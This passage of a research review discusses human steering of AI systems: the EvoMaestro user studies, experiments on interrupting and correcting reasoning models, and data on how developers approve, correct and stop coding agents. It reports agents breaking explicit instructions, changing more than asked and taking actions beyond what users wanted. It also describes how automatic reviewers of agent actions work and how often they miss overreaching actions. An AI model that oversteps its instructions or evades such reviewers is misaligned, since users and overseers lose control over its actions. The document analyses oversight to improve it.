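Liang and colleagues then tested EvoMaestro with 12 people, three of whom had taken part in the interviews. Each person used both EvoMaestro and ShinkaEvolve's own display, on two problems: planning a drone's path and assigning computing tasks to servers. With each display, they spent 15 minutes examining about 50 programs and 10 minutes on interventions. They could carry out the interventions in EvoMaestro, but with ShinkaEvolve's display they could only write down what they would have done.

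Afterwards they rated eight statements about each display and filled in NASA-TLX, a standard workload questionnaire. The table gives some of the median ratings, all on seven-point scales.

| Measure | EvoMaestro | ShinkaEvolve display | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding how the programs evolved (higher is better) | 6 | 5 | 0.016 |
| Comparing programs (higher is better) | 6 | 5 | 0.020 |
| Helpfulness for the task (higher is better) | 7 | 5 | 0.002 |
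| Overall workload (lower is better) | 3.08 | 4.25 | 0.004 |
| Frustration (lower is better) | 2 | 4 | 0.004 |
| Effort (lower is better) | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0.254 |
| Own performance (lower is better) | 3 | 3 | 0.992 |

EvoMaestro did significantly better on all eight statements. With a standard correction for testing eight at once, only the difference in helpfulness for the task would remain significant. But all eight differences favor EvoMaestro, so the general preference for it is probably real.

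These ratings record how well people felt they understood the search. The exercises included finding programs that exploited a weakness in the scoring, which could have tested understanding directly, but the results are ratings and comments rather than marks for correct answers. Some of the benefit may also have come from the chat assistant, which was the highest-rated feature and was missing from ShinkaEvolve's display. Adding the same assistant to that display would have shown how much the new layout contributed.

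Liang and colleagues state that their study did not evaluate the quality of the final programs, so it is evidence of better self-reported understanding and lower workload, but not of a better search. One participant called interventions "necessary for producing better results", but nobody tested this. The researchers could have done so by carrying out the interventions that participants wrote down for the other display and comparing the resulting programs with ones the search produced by itself.

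### Seven days without an unguided run

The longer trial had one user, a doctoral student in theoretical computer science who co-wrote the paper. He spent about 16 hours over seven days evolving programs that route traffic through a large computing cluster. EvoMaestro first made 92 programs automatically, and the best scored about 44,000.

He noticed that the leading programs finished within 20 seconds although the rules allowed 50. He told the model to write a program that kept searching until just before the limit, and the new program scored 44,500. He then merged the earlier leader with a program that used a complementary method, and the merged program scored 45,000. The run produced more than 200 programs, and the best, number 144, scored 45,800.

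That is a gain of about 4% after he started steering, but no unguided run continued from the same 92 programs, so nobody knows how much of it he contributed. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 121 automatic runs by four systems. The typical run found its best program about halfway through on programming-contest problems and about three quarters of the way through on mathematical problems. The co-author began steering less than halfway through his run, so the search might well have improved without him.

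A single good result after a suggestion is also weak evidence that the suggestion helped. Pelleriti and colleagues took 36 prompts that had led to a new best program and ran each one ten more times. The new programs were almost never the same as the original and typically scored 76% as high. To test the 50-second suggestion, someone could run the same prompt many times with and without it. Testing a week of steering would require restarting several times from the 92 saved programs, with and without the expert.

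Expert-guided runs shouldn't be compared only with unguided ones, because better automatic methods can replace human guidance, as they did in route planning. Pelleriti and colleagues took 15 programs from the middle of runs and had a standard optimiser adjust the numbers in each program's code. With only 24 evaluations per program, the optimiser matched or beat the run's final result in 13 cases. If an expert's suggestions mainly lead to better-chosen numbers, an optimiser would be a way to find them with less effort.

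The final score should also come from tests that the search hasn't used. On one contest problem, a ShinkaEvolve run improved its public score but lost 1,610 rating points on the hidden tests.

### Does merging work against evolution?

One of the eight people interviewed wondered whether merging programs might "go against the original intent of evolutionary computation", while two others liked the idea of merging. Taken literally, the worry is mistaken, because combining parents is a standard part of evolutionary search and ShinkaEvolve does it automatically. A merge also adds a program without removing either parent, so it doesn't immediately reduce variety.

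ShinkaEvolve never lets an island's best program migrate, because that would make the islands more alike. An expert can bypass this rule by merging the best programs from two islands, and EvoMaestro slightly favours merge partners from other islands. If the merged program scores well, its descendants may later crowd out other approaches. This happens more slowly because a program's weight falls as it has more children, so that a program with four children has a fifth of its original weight. But each new child starts at full weight, since it has no children yet.

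Automatic searches suggest that mixing islands can still be worthwhile. *PACEvolve* (2026) reports ten runs of each version of a search for formulas that fit data. Letting the search backtrack eliminated the worst runs but slightly hurt the best ones. Adding a rule for sampling across islands raised the average considerably and still prevented the worst runs. The choice of what to combine also matters. In *PACE* (2026), which transfers pieces of code between programs, choosing the pieces at random instead of by past success made results much worse. Either an expert or an automatic rule might choose the pieces well.

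Bans carry a more direct risk. If an island has eight programs with equal chances and the expert bans three, each remaining program's chance of being the next parent rises from 12.5% to 20%. This saves effort if the three were dead ends, but a low score doesn't prove that they were. The ancestors of Picbreeder's best pictures often looked unpromising. In tests on packing circles into a square, Lange and colleagues found that always breeding from the best program worked well at first and then stalled, while their weighted choice kept improving. An expert who bans all but the leading programs would make the search more like the version that stalled.

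Banning only a few programs is less dangerous. In Pelleriti and colleagues' mathematical runs, which each contained about 88 different programs, the typical winning program was only six steps from the starting program. Someone who banned five programs at random would ban at least one of the winner's direct ancestors about 30% of the time. Even then, the ban does no harm if that ancestor has already produced the next program in the winner's lineage.

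A ban may also achieve less than the expert expects. One participant in the user study felt that banning solved the problem of the model "wasting tokens repeating the same strategy". But a ban blocks only a specific program, so the model can still write something very similar from another parent. In Pelleriti and colleagues' runs, about 30% of the lines that models added were exact copies of lines deleted earlier in the same line of descent. Rejecting near-copies addresses this more directly, and it clearly improved ShinkaEvolve's results. *Where Autonomy Belongs* (2026) describes another remedy, in which each request for new guidance during a run includes earlier advice and its results, with an instruction not to repeat advice that failed unless conditions have changed.

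The model itself may reduce variety more than the expert does. Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026), in *Mutation Without Variation*, had models mutate small programs 300 times in a row and kept every valid result, so no score guided the search. In 87% of these chains, more than 93% of the mutations returned to a program structure that had already appeared. Ordinary random mutation showed no comparable narrowing. The experiment used a tiny programming language, so the figures may not apply to AlphaEvolve's much longer programs.

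A suggestion from outside the model's habits could therefore increase variety. But in the seven-day run, the 50-second suggestion and the merge that followed both built on the best of the first 92 programs, which refines a search rather than widening it. EvoMaestro already calculates how different its programs' strategies are, so tracking that figure in steered and unguided runs would be a simple test of the worry about merging.

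## Interrupting and redirecting a reasoning model

Someone steering program evolution can step in between programs, but a reasoning model's trace has no such gaps. A user may notice a mistake or change their mind while the model is still writing, and the wait for it to finish can be long. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, one open model took more than six minutes on average to solve a programming problem.

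A user can usually press stop or send a message. Researchers who run the model themselves can also write text into its reasoning trace or change its internal state. Most of the evidence comes from these stronger interventions. In the experiments, a script or another language model usually plays the user.

### Cutting a trace in the middle

In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) give models a problem about a two-digit number. Putting a 5 in front of it makes a three-digit number that is 12 less than nine times the original. If the number is N, then 500 + N = 9N − 12, so 8N = 512 and N is 64. A user who interrupts a model halfway through this problem might want one of three things:

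- An answer now: the model has to stop reasoning and give its best answer.
- A faster answer: the model can go on reasoning but should finish sooner.
- An answer to a different problem: the 12 should have been 20, which makes the number 65.

*Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* covers all three. The researchers first let a model solve each problem without interruption and measured the length of its trace. They then cut the trace after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of that length, inserted the interruption and let the model continue. The main results come from three fairly small open models (Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Magistral Small) on school maths, competition maths and programming. The researchers couldn't run the same test on closed models, because outsiders can't cut into a trace through the companies' interfaces.

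When the models had to answer at once, they were generally more accurate the later they were interrupted. Stopping early therefore gives a usable but worse answer, as it does with a route optimiser. But on hard problems, demanding an answer early could make it up to ten times longer than usual, because the model kept reasoning inside the answer. In programming tasks, it sometimes reasoned in code comments. The researchers call this reasoning leakage, and it means a user who asks for an immediate answer may still have to wait. In maths, forcing the models to start with the answer in a fixed format shortened their responses but reduced their accuracy.

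Asking for a faster answer did little harm on easy problems. On hard ones, accuracy dropped by up to 30%, mostly because models ended their reasoning almost immediately and gave a wrong answer. The researchers call this panic, defined as using less than 1% of the remaining space for reasoning. They attribute up to 80% of the lost accuracy to panic, and over 90% of the new errors when the request came 30% of the way through the reasoning. Panic can account for most of the damage even when it is uncommon. In one test on competition maths, Qwen3-8B panicked in only 3.8% of runs. Requests near the end sometimes made the response longer because the model used extra words on the request itself.

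### A correction that the model doesn't believe

To test how models handle changed problems, the researchers gave them an altered version of a standard problem and then sent an update that restored the original. In the example above, the model would start with 20 and later receive the correct figure, 12. GPT-5 wrote the updates and the researchers checked them. When the models received only the altered problems, they almost never gave the original answers, so they weren't just recalling answers from training.

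Accuracy fell by up to 60% when the update came late. In roughly 80% of the errors after an update at the 30% mark, the model questioned whether the update was correct and failed to use it. The researchers call this self-doubt, and it happened even though the initial instructions told the model to expect updates.

The researchers inserted a passage after the update, written in the model's own voice, saying that the model had verified that the update came from the user. This removed the problem on the two easier maths sets and reduced it on competition maths and programming.

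Users can't write into a model's trace like this, but they can send a message. When the researchers delivered the update as a new user message, the models did better than with the bare insertion and slightly worse than with the added passage. Some of the self-doubt therefore came from the delivery method, and the 60% figure may be too high for updates sent as ordinary messages.

A successful update also saves computation. If a user restarts a model that is 90% of the way through, the two runs together take 190% of the normal amount of reasoning. With the added passage, GPT-OSS never used more than 110% of the normal amount on the programming problems, however late the update came.

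Von Recum and colleagues show why it might be unwise to train models to accept whatever appears in their traces. They damaged the traces of nine open models on problems that all nine could solve. In the problem about the two-digit number, they inserted a false rule about multiplying by nine. They added random characters or a Wikipedia paragraph to other traces. In most settings the models recovered on nearly every problem, meaning that at least five of eight continuations reached the right answer.

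Recovery often began with a phrase like "wait" or "let me check". When the researchers paraphrased a trace without changing its content, such phrases became rarer and accuracy fell. Recovery also took extra reasoning, and irrelevant or misleading insertions could make a trace more than 200% longer.

Questioning inserted text therefore protects a model from false steps but can also make it reject a genuine correction. The added passage about having verified the update doesn't solve this problem, because anyone who can write into the trace could add the same words to a false update. The model has better reason to trust a clearly marked user message, if the surrounding software prevents other text from imitating one.

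### Finding new evidence but answering the old question

A model can also act on an update and still give the wrong answer. In *STEERSEARCH*, Thakur, Liao and colleagues (2026) studied models that look up documents as they reason. In one example, a user asks which team Louis Dunbar played for, and the model finds that it was the Harlem Globetrotters. The user then interrupts to ask how many countries the team has played in. A model may look up the information it needs for the second question but still answer the first. Thakur and colleagues call this answer-target anchoring.

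The researchers trained models on searches in which a script inserted new questions at varying times. The models kept the evidence they had found, but the script deleted any answer they gave before the last question arrived. Only a correct answer to that last question earned the main reward. For comparison, the researchers trained the same models with Search-R1, an existing method in which the question never changes.

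The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over four sets of questions that require several linked facts. The first column of results is an average of the published scores.

| Model | Training | One complete question | Parts sent as interruptions | All parts listed at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Fixed question | 33.9 | 11.1 | 16.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Changing questions | 36.1 | 31.3 | 30.6 |
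| Qwen3-4B | Fixed question | 41.5 | 36.6 | 34.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | Changing questions | 42.3 | 44.6 | 38.7 |

Training on changing questions clearly helped, especially with the weaker model. But with ordinary training, that model got only 16.5% right even when it could see all the parts from the start, so much of its difficulty came from handling a chain of questions and working out which one to answer, rather than from interruption. The stronger model lost only about five points when the parts arrived as interruptions. The new training also had a smaller advantage in a larger, 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5.

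The researchers tried adding a reward for reasoning that moves towards the new question. A separate program measured how similar the model's reasoning was to the conversation including the new question, and how similar it was to the conversation before that question was asked. The more the first score exceeded the second, the larger the reward. This raised the score on interrupted questions to 39.6% for Qwen2.5 and 45.1% for Qwen3.

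Leaving old answers in the trace did more harm than leaving unfinished reasoning. A user who wants to change the question may therefore do better to interrupt the model before it answers than to follow up afterward. The training also helped on conversations that people had written, but a script sent the questions during the model's search, so none of the writers was reacting to what the model had just found.

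*EchoChain* (2026), a test of spoken assistants that users interrupt mid-sentence, includes cases where the assistant drops the original task and deals only with the interruption. It also describes assistants that take in a change but lose it as they continue speaking.

Interrupting an agent is harder still when it has already acted. In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 165 website tasks, such as shopping and managing software projects, where an action can permanently change the site. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote most of the user messages, and the researchers reviewed them. Each message added a requirement, corrected a mistake or withdrew a detail. By default, the message arrived 60% of the way through the original run.

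When a message sent mid-task added a requirement, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 completed 55% of the tasks, compared with 13% when it never got the message. With Mistral Large 3, the weakest model, the agent completed 22% with the message and 8% without it. Most successful runs finished within about ten actions of the interruption. All six models in the study date from 2025, so current agents probably do better.

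These gains show that the agents used the new information, but not how much the interruption hurt their performance. Measuring that would also have required runs in which the agent had the complete request from the start. The best timing also differed between models, with the strongest doing best when the message came late and smaller ones when it came early.

### Why the moment matters

In the experiments on maths problems, false steps did more harm early in the trace, whereas genuine changes to the problem failed more often when they came late. Both results make sense if the reasoning already in the trace pulls the model towards its existing answer. Late in a trace, enough reasoning may have built up to outweigh a correction as well as a false step.

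Some points in a trace also matter much more than others. In *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens*, Shen, Sheng and colleagues (2026) had a very small model solve maths problems while a program compared its prediction for each token (a word or part of a word) with that of a larger reasoning model. Where the predictions differed sharply, the larger model wrote that one token and the small model continued from there.

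Planning words, such as those that start a check or choose an approach, made up 1.9% of the text the researchers classified but 33.3% of the larger model's takeovers. The sharpest disagreements were most common about 5% of the way through. The researchers also tried replacing tokens at random and only the earliest ones.

| Tokens the larger model wrote | Share of all tokens | Average accuracy on six maths tests |
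|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 13.0% |
| Random ones | 25% | 26.4% |
| The earliest ones | 25% | 25.7% |
| Those with the sharpest disagreement | about 4% | 29.1% |
| Those with the sharpest disagreement | about 13% | 52.4% |

The help has to come where the small model is about to take a different path. The comparison with the earliest tokens shows that stepping in early isn't enough. Planning is only part of the explanation, since two thirds of the takeovers fell on other kinds of words.

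No user could steer like this, because the larger model checked every token and was far better at maths to begin with, with an average accuracy of 78.1% on its own. But Shen and colleagues report that the small model's uncertainty also worked fairly well as a signal for when to step in. An interface could use the same signal to pause and ask the user a question. That seems more promising than expecting people to spot the crucial word as it appears, though it would have to be tested with people.

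Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, looked for the moment when a model settles on a type of behaviour, such as refusing a request. They cut reasoning traces after each sentence and had the model finish ten times from each cut. For one request, the model complied 70% of the time after a first sentence beginning "Okay, so I need to" and 40% of the time after one beginning "Alright, so I need to". The researchers take this as a sign that small differences in wording can have large effects. But that is seven continuations out of ten against four out of ten, a difference that could easily be chance.

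Their broader result is more secure. When the same model answered each prompt ten times, its behaviour varied on between 23% and 88% of prompts, depending on the model and the type of behaviour. For many requests, then, the outcome is still open when the model starts to reason, and an early intervention could change it.

### Showing the plan before the reasoning

A user can correct a model early only if the model shows some of its work early. In *PLANTAIN*, Liang, Berant and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of Qwen3 to show a short plan before reasoning further. If the user rejects the plan, the model writes a different one before continuing. *PLANTAIN* reports about 6% better accuracy than with ordinary reasoning, and a first response over 60% sooner.

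In the experiments, another language model played the user. It saw the request and the plan but not the reasoning behind the plan. It rejected 22% of first plans and accepted the next attempt in about 60% of those cases. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over maths, programming, database queries and reading comprehension.

| Method | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Reason, then answer | 56.9 | 59.0 |
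| Show a plan, then answer | 58.8 | 61.6 |
| Reason, then answer, and start again if the judge rejects the answer | 60.5 | 63.6 |
| Show a plan, and replace it if the judge rejects it | 61.8 | 64.8 |
| Reason, then answer, with twice the space | 59.8 | 63.5 |
| Show a plan, and replace it if the judge rejects it, with twice the space | 62.2 | 65.4 |

Much of the advantage comes from the limit on how much the models could write. Ordinary reasoning often hit that limit, and doubling it for both methods shrank the gap from five or six points to about two. Judging finished answers also came within about 1.3 points of judging plans. An early plan therefore mainly saves time, because the judge can reject a bad approach before the model spends thousands of tokens on it.

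The 60% figure counts the tokens before the user sees anything, and the user first sees a plan instead of an answer. The plan is useful only if the user can tell whether it is good. People in He and colleagues' study mostly trusted flawed plans, so a real user might reject fewer of them than the judge did.

However, every task in the experiment had a correct answer that didn't depend on the user, so the judge could contribute a second opinion but not a preference that only the user knew. Early plans may be more useful for requests like planning a holiday, where the model could choose a reasonable itinerary that the user doesn't want. Liang, Berant and colleagues suggest studies with people, including tests on vague requests.

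### Steering with a single word

Reasoning models tend to begin each kind of step with particular words. "Wait" usually leads to a check, "Alternatively" to a new approach and "Next" to another step in the same direction. In *Test-time Prompt Intervention*, Yang, Si and colleagues (2025) inserted such words to change what a model did next. This cut reasoning traces to between 40.5% and 50.4% of their usual length on maths and science tests, with similar or better accuracy.

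The researchers describe their method as a way for people to contribute their problem-solving expertise. In the tests, however, a program chose where to intervene. It tried several openings and kept the most promising continuation, judging partly by how confident the model was in it. Simpler versions, which followed a pattern the researchers fixed in advance, shortened the reasoning on easy problems but lowered accuracy on hard ones.

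One reason for cutting back on checks was that Qwen3-8B wrote 12.5 times as many checking steps on maths problems it got wrong as on those it got right. Hard problems produce both more checks and more mistakes, so this doesn't show that checking caused the errors. Von Recum and colleagues' results suggest that models use some of those checks to recover. A user who steers a model away from checking may get a quicker answer but miss an error.

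### Does changing the plan change the action?

Steering a model's reasoning is useful only if its actions follow that reasoning. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with GPT-OSS-20B in a small maze drawn in text. The model had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. At each step it reasoned and then moved left, right, up or down.

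The researchers stopped the reasoning at many points and forced the model to choose a move immediately. The model changed its preferred move six times on average before settling, typically about halfway through the trace. The researchers could identify where the model stated its choice in 753 decisions, and in 752 of them its preference had already settled, typically 523 tokens earlier. Someone who waits for the model to announce a move before objecting will therefore usually be objecting to a settled choice.

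It may still be possible to change that choice. The researchers inserted a sentence saying that the model's second-favourite move was correct, then forced the model to choose again. This changed the model's preference every time when it had given its eventual move a probability below 70%, and in 62.5% of cases when that probability was 95% or more. A neutral sentence changed the preference in 9.6% of cases overall.

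Those percentages measure how strongly a sentence influences the next choice, but not whether the change would last, because the model had to choose immediately after the insertion, before it could question it. In the interruption experiments, models could continue reasoning, and their reasoning often led them to reject an update.

Changing the model's internal state worked much less well. A program could read from that state, with fair accuracy, how close the model was to a decision. But when the researchers shifted the state in a direction associated with a particular move, the model chose that move in only 3.6% of cases, the same rate as after a random shift of the same size. When they replaced the entire state over the last 12 tokens with the state from a different decision, the model chose that decision's move in 20.8% of cases.

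Okcu and colleagues caution that the model may still use the information in its internal state. Their result shows only that these particular changes, in these places, didn't control the move, and it comes from one model and one maze.

*Reasoning as a Distribution* (Cercola, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a study of simulated robots, seems at first to show the reverse. The researchers gave a robot's controller a plan encoded as a few numbers that specified, for example, which of two identical cubes to pick up. They measured steering as the difference in the robot's behavior under opposite commands. If the robot lifts the left cube in 60% of runs when told to take the left one and in 6% when told to take the right one, the effect is +0.54.

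That was the effect of steering the numerical plan, while steering a plan written in words had an effect of only +0.02. When the researchers gave the robot contradictory numerical and written plans, it followed the numerical one in all 240 runs.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the written plan. The researchers had trained a component to pass the numerical plan to the controller. When they gave the written plan a matching component, the robot almost stopped grasping cubes, so they couldn't measure steering properly. The written plan they did test led to more successful grasps than the numerical one (50% against 33%), but often of the wrong cube. The result shows that one way of connecting a written plan to a robot failed, but not whether a better one would work.

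Training seems to explain the difference between the two studies better than the distinction between words and numbers does. Cercola and colleagues trained the robot's controller to use the numerical plan. Okcu and colleagues altered a state that GPT-OSS had developed for its own use, without training the model to respond to the change. GPT-OSS did, however, have a lot of practice continuing from text. A plan may therefore control an action mainly when the part of the system that acts has learned to depend on it.

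Kortukov and colleagues' steering method also works through text. The model writes several versions of the next sentence, and a program trained on the model's internal states picks the one that seems most likely to lead to the desired behaviour. This resembles interactive evolution, except that there a person picks the candidate. With GPT-OSS-20B, the method worked on two types of behaviour where directly changing the model's internal state had failed.

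### When a plan has nothing to add

Even a controller trained to use a plan may have little reason to rely on it. If a robot can see only one cube, a plan to pick up that cube tells it nothing new. Cercola and colleagues measure this overlap as

R = 1 − H / ln m

where m is the number of options and H is how uncertain the choice remains after a program has used the controller's information to predict it. With two identical cubes and no other clue, H equals ln 2 and R is 0, so the plan has to supply the whole decision. If the scene makes one choice 90% likely, R is about 0.53. If it settles the choice completely, R is 1 and the plan is redundant.

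One test of this idea changed only the robot's training examples. In the original set, the robot usually made the same choice in the same scene, and R was 0.47. In the new set, it took either of two bowls in identical scenes, and R was 0. The effect of steering the plan rose from +0.19 to +0.65. This is good evidence for the explanation because the robot's controller and the tasks stayed the same. However, adding a plan still made the robot's grasp less reliable.

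If the same holds for language models, a user will achieve little by rewording a step that follows from the request. An edit should matter more when it settles something the model can't work out, such as the dispatcher's instruction to visit the clinic first because of the signature. Cercola and colleagues tested only simulated robots and a maze, and say they don't know how far the principle extends.

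### Finding the step to correct

To correct a model's reasoning, a user also has to find the part that affects the answer. A reasoning trace that leads to a correct answer can still contain a bad argument. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) points out that some well-known reasoning models were trained largely by rewarding correct final answers, without anyone grading the reasoning. The paper therefore treats the correctness of the answer and the validity of the trace as separate questions.

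A trace can also leave out what influenced the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews experiments in which researchers put a hint in the question, and models often used the hint without mentioning it. It also cites work showing that models can continue reasoning long after they have settled on an answer, which fits the maze results. A user might therefore correct a step that no longer affects the answer. However, there is some evidence that traces tend to be more faithful when a model needs the written reasoning to solve the problem.

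Tests of individual steps are the most useful for steering. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) notes that tests of a whole trace can show whether the answer depends on the reasoning, but not which steps it depends on. The paper measures how much each step helps to predict what the model writes next, given the steps before it. A step that scores zero would be a poor place to intervene, even if it looks important.

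Almost any disruption can make an answer worse, so seeing the answer get worse after changing a step isn't enough to show that the step mattered. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) uses a stricter test, in which the researchers know in advance what the new answer should be. They also run the usual test, editing the text, on the same problems to measure how much the results differ.

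The problem about the two-digit number shows why a known target helps. Suppose someone changes the 12 in the model's equation to 20. If the model then answers 65, it has used the edited equation. If it still answers 64, it has either ignored the edit or gone back to the original question. If it answers 71, the edit may have disrupted its reasoning.

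## Interruptions and approvals in everyday use of coding agents

Most of the interruption experiments had no real users, but records from coding agents show how people steer them during real work. The largest records come from Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, and OpenAI has published comparable figures for its agent, Codex. Both companies are reporting on their own products, and outsiders can't check most of the numbers. Academic researchers have smaller collections of logs and surveys.

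### Approving, correcting and stopping

A developer can respond to a working agent in three ways, which the records sometimes mix:

- Approve a single action: the agent asks to run a command, and the developer says yes.
- Correct the plan: the developer rejects or edits a plan, or sends a message that changes what the agent should do.
- Stop the run: the developer presses a key and the agent stops working.

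Users steer a coding agent's search only when they correct or stop it. Approving an action lets the agent do what it was about to do anyway. Refusing one is closer to a correction, because the agent has to find another way.

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports how often users interrupt a coding agent's turn, which lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Users with about ten sessions of experience interrupted 5% of turns, and more experienced users about 9%. Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32%, the user supplied a correction or missing technical context; in 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much; in 14%, the user already had enough help or wanted to take the next step personally; and in 5%, the user changed the requirements.

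Most corrections come after a turn has ended. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had chosen to publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted 4.5% of turns but objected to the result of 45.7%. A language model identified the objections, which include reports that something doesn't work. Users usually lose little time by waiting for a turn to end, since the median turn lasted about 20 seconds in these logs and 45 seconds in Anthropic's.

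A few turns run much longer. According to Anthropic, the longest turn in a thousand lasted under 25 minutes in early autumn 2025 and over 45 minutes by January 2026, then became somewhat shorter. Baumann and colleagues put the figure at 55 minutes. These times measure how long the agent worked without stopping, not whether anyone was watching.

When people do step in, they mostly want to change the agent's direction. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers. The reasons they chose for intervening included the agent misunderstanding the task or heading the wrong way (65%) and changing more than they had asked for (51%). Only 34% chose a risky or destructive command.

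*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in 20,574 logged sessions, some from an earlier release of *SWE-chat*. Of 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected, 38% involved the agent breaking an explicit instruction and 27% involved it misreading what the developer wanted. Of the visible resolutions, 91% needed an explicit correction from the user, but this figure is less informative than it sounds because the study counted only episodes in which the user had objected.

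### Why people approve almost everything

Claude Code originally asked for permission before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests and attributes this to "approval fatigue". Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a newer figure of 97%.

The rate alone doesn't show that people are tired. Suppose one request in 100 is dangerous. A developer who reads everything and refuses only the dangerous request approves 99%, and one who clicks yes without looking approves 100%. A high rate could also mean that people trust the agent for good reason, or that the requests are too trivial to refuse. Different data would support each reading:

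| Reading | Data that would support it |
|---|---|
| Fatigue | The same person catches fewer bad requests as a session goes on, and more again after a break |
| Justified trust | Independent experts approve nearly all the same requests, including the consequential ones, and users become more careful after the agent makes a mistake |
| Trivial requests | People approve nearly all harmless requests, but far fewer as the possible damage grows |

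A study could test all three by recording how long people take to answer each request, how many they have already answered, how much damage the action could do, and what an expert would have decided. It could also plant dangerous requests at random points in people's ordinary work.

In a test run for Anthropic, an outside vendor had 1,053 paid testers do coding tasks. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

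The decline fits fatigue, and ordinary users could also tire, since Anthropic puts their average use at 20 hours a week. But the testers who reached 50 requests may just have been the ones who clicked fastest. Fatigue also can't be the main problem, because testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even early on. The testers may have been less careful than developers usually are, since they were in a test environment with none of their own code at risk.

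OpenAI's data support the idea that there is usually little to refuse. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a second model that reviews actions for which Codex would otherwise need a person's permission. It approves about 99% of them. Fatigue doesn't explain this rate, since models don't get tired, so even an attentive reviewer would probably approve nearly everything. However, the model missed about 10% of artificial test requests that went beyond what the user wanted, so it is an imperfect standard.

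Claude Code users refuse 3% of approval requests, three times the share that OpenAI's reviewer refuses. The two products require approval for different actions, but some of the extra refusals may be users correcting the agent's direction rather than rejecting dangerous actions.

People also refuse much more often when the request contains a real choice. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, so they still read some requests and don't trust the agent on everything. Rejecting a plan is also a normal way to improve it, because the reject option lets the user tell the agent what to change.

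The survey suggests that developers are only somewhat more careful with riskier actions. Across the seven types of action Wu and colleagues asked about, the share of developers who often approved without close review ranged from 36% for access to the internet and connected tools to 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files. Developers who reviewed code carefully didn't reliably review actions carefully. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

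On this evidence, harmless requests probably account for most of the 97%, and inattention explains how the rare dangerous request gets approved. Fatigue seems to worsen inattention. Justified trust is the hardest explanation to assess, because nobody has published expert judgements of a representative sample of approved requests.

### Handing approval to a second model

According to Anthropic, by June 2026, 62% of users had at some point switched off approval requests or told Claude Code not to ask again about a shell command, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with nearly all checks off. The 97% figure therefore covers only the requests that users still received.

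Anthropic's alternative is auto mode, which it launched on March 24, 2026, as Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) records. It works in several steps:

1. Reading files and editing them within the project go ahead without a check.
2. For most other actions, a second model compares the action with what the user has asked for. It sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk it into approving.
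3. A quick first check lets most actions through. The model reasons more carefully about any that look suspicious.
4. If it blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way.
5. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the decisions go back to the user.

In Anthropic's first tests, this check wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted. The company acknowledged that auto mode could be a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully. In the later experiment, paid testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the check blocked 89% of the same commands.

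Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker because users chose their own mode. Anthropic's documentation page *Choose a permission mode* recommends manual approval for sensitive work, so the manual-approval sessions may already have been riskier. Anthropic published both results when it announced that auto mode would become the default on most of its non-enterprise plans, so it had an interest in showing that manual approval worked badly.

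Automatic review can leave few decisions for the user. In an illustrative OpenAI snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions, 9,280 stayed inside a restricted area where Codex needs no permission. A reviewing model approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer route after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three. With manual approval, the user would have faced all 720 requests.

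If people were approving most requests without thinking, they lose little steering when a model takes over approving requests, and they could use the freed attention to correct the agent's direction. In the drone experiments, frequent prompts took operators' attention away from the map. But each approval request also made the coding agent pause, which gave the user a moment to notice that it was going the wrong way. Auto mode removes most of those pauses, and according to its documentation, it also encourages Claude to keep working without asking clarifying questions. In Baumann and colleagues' logs, the agent already asked such questions in only about 3% of turns.

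### More automatic approval, more interruptions

Even before auto mode, users turned to automatic approval more often as they gained experience. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and that this share rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Over a similar range of experience, interruptions rose from 5% to 9% of turns.

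Anthropic interprets the figures as showing that experienced users stop checking each action and instead watch the agent, stepping in when something goes wrong. The Decoder, a technology news site, concluded from the same figures that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". The intervention rate rises by only four percentage points, though this nearly doubles it.

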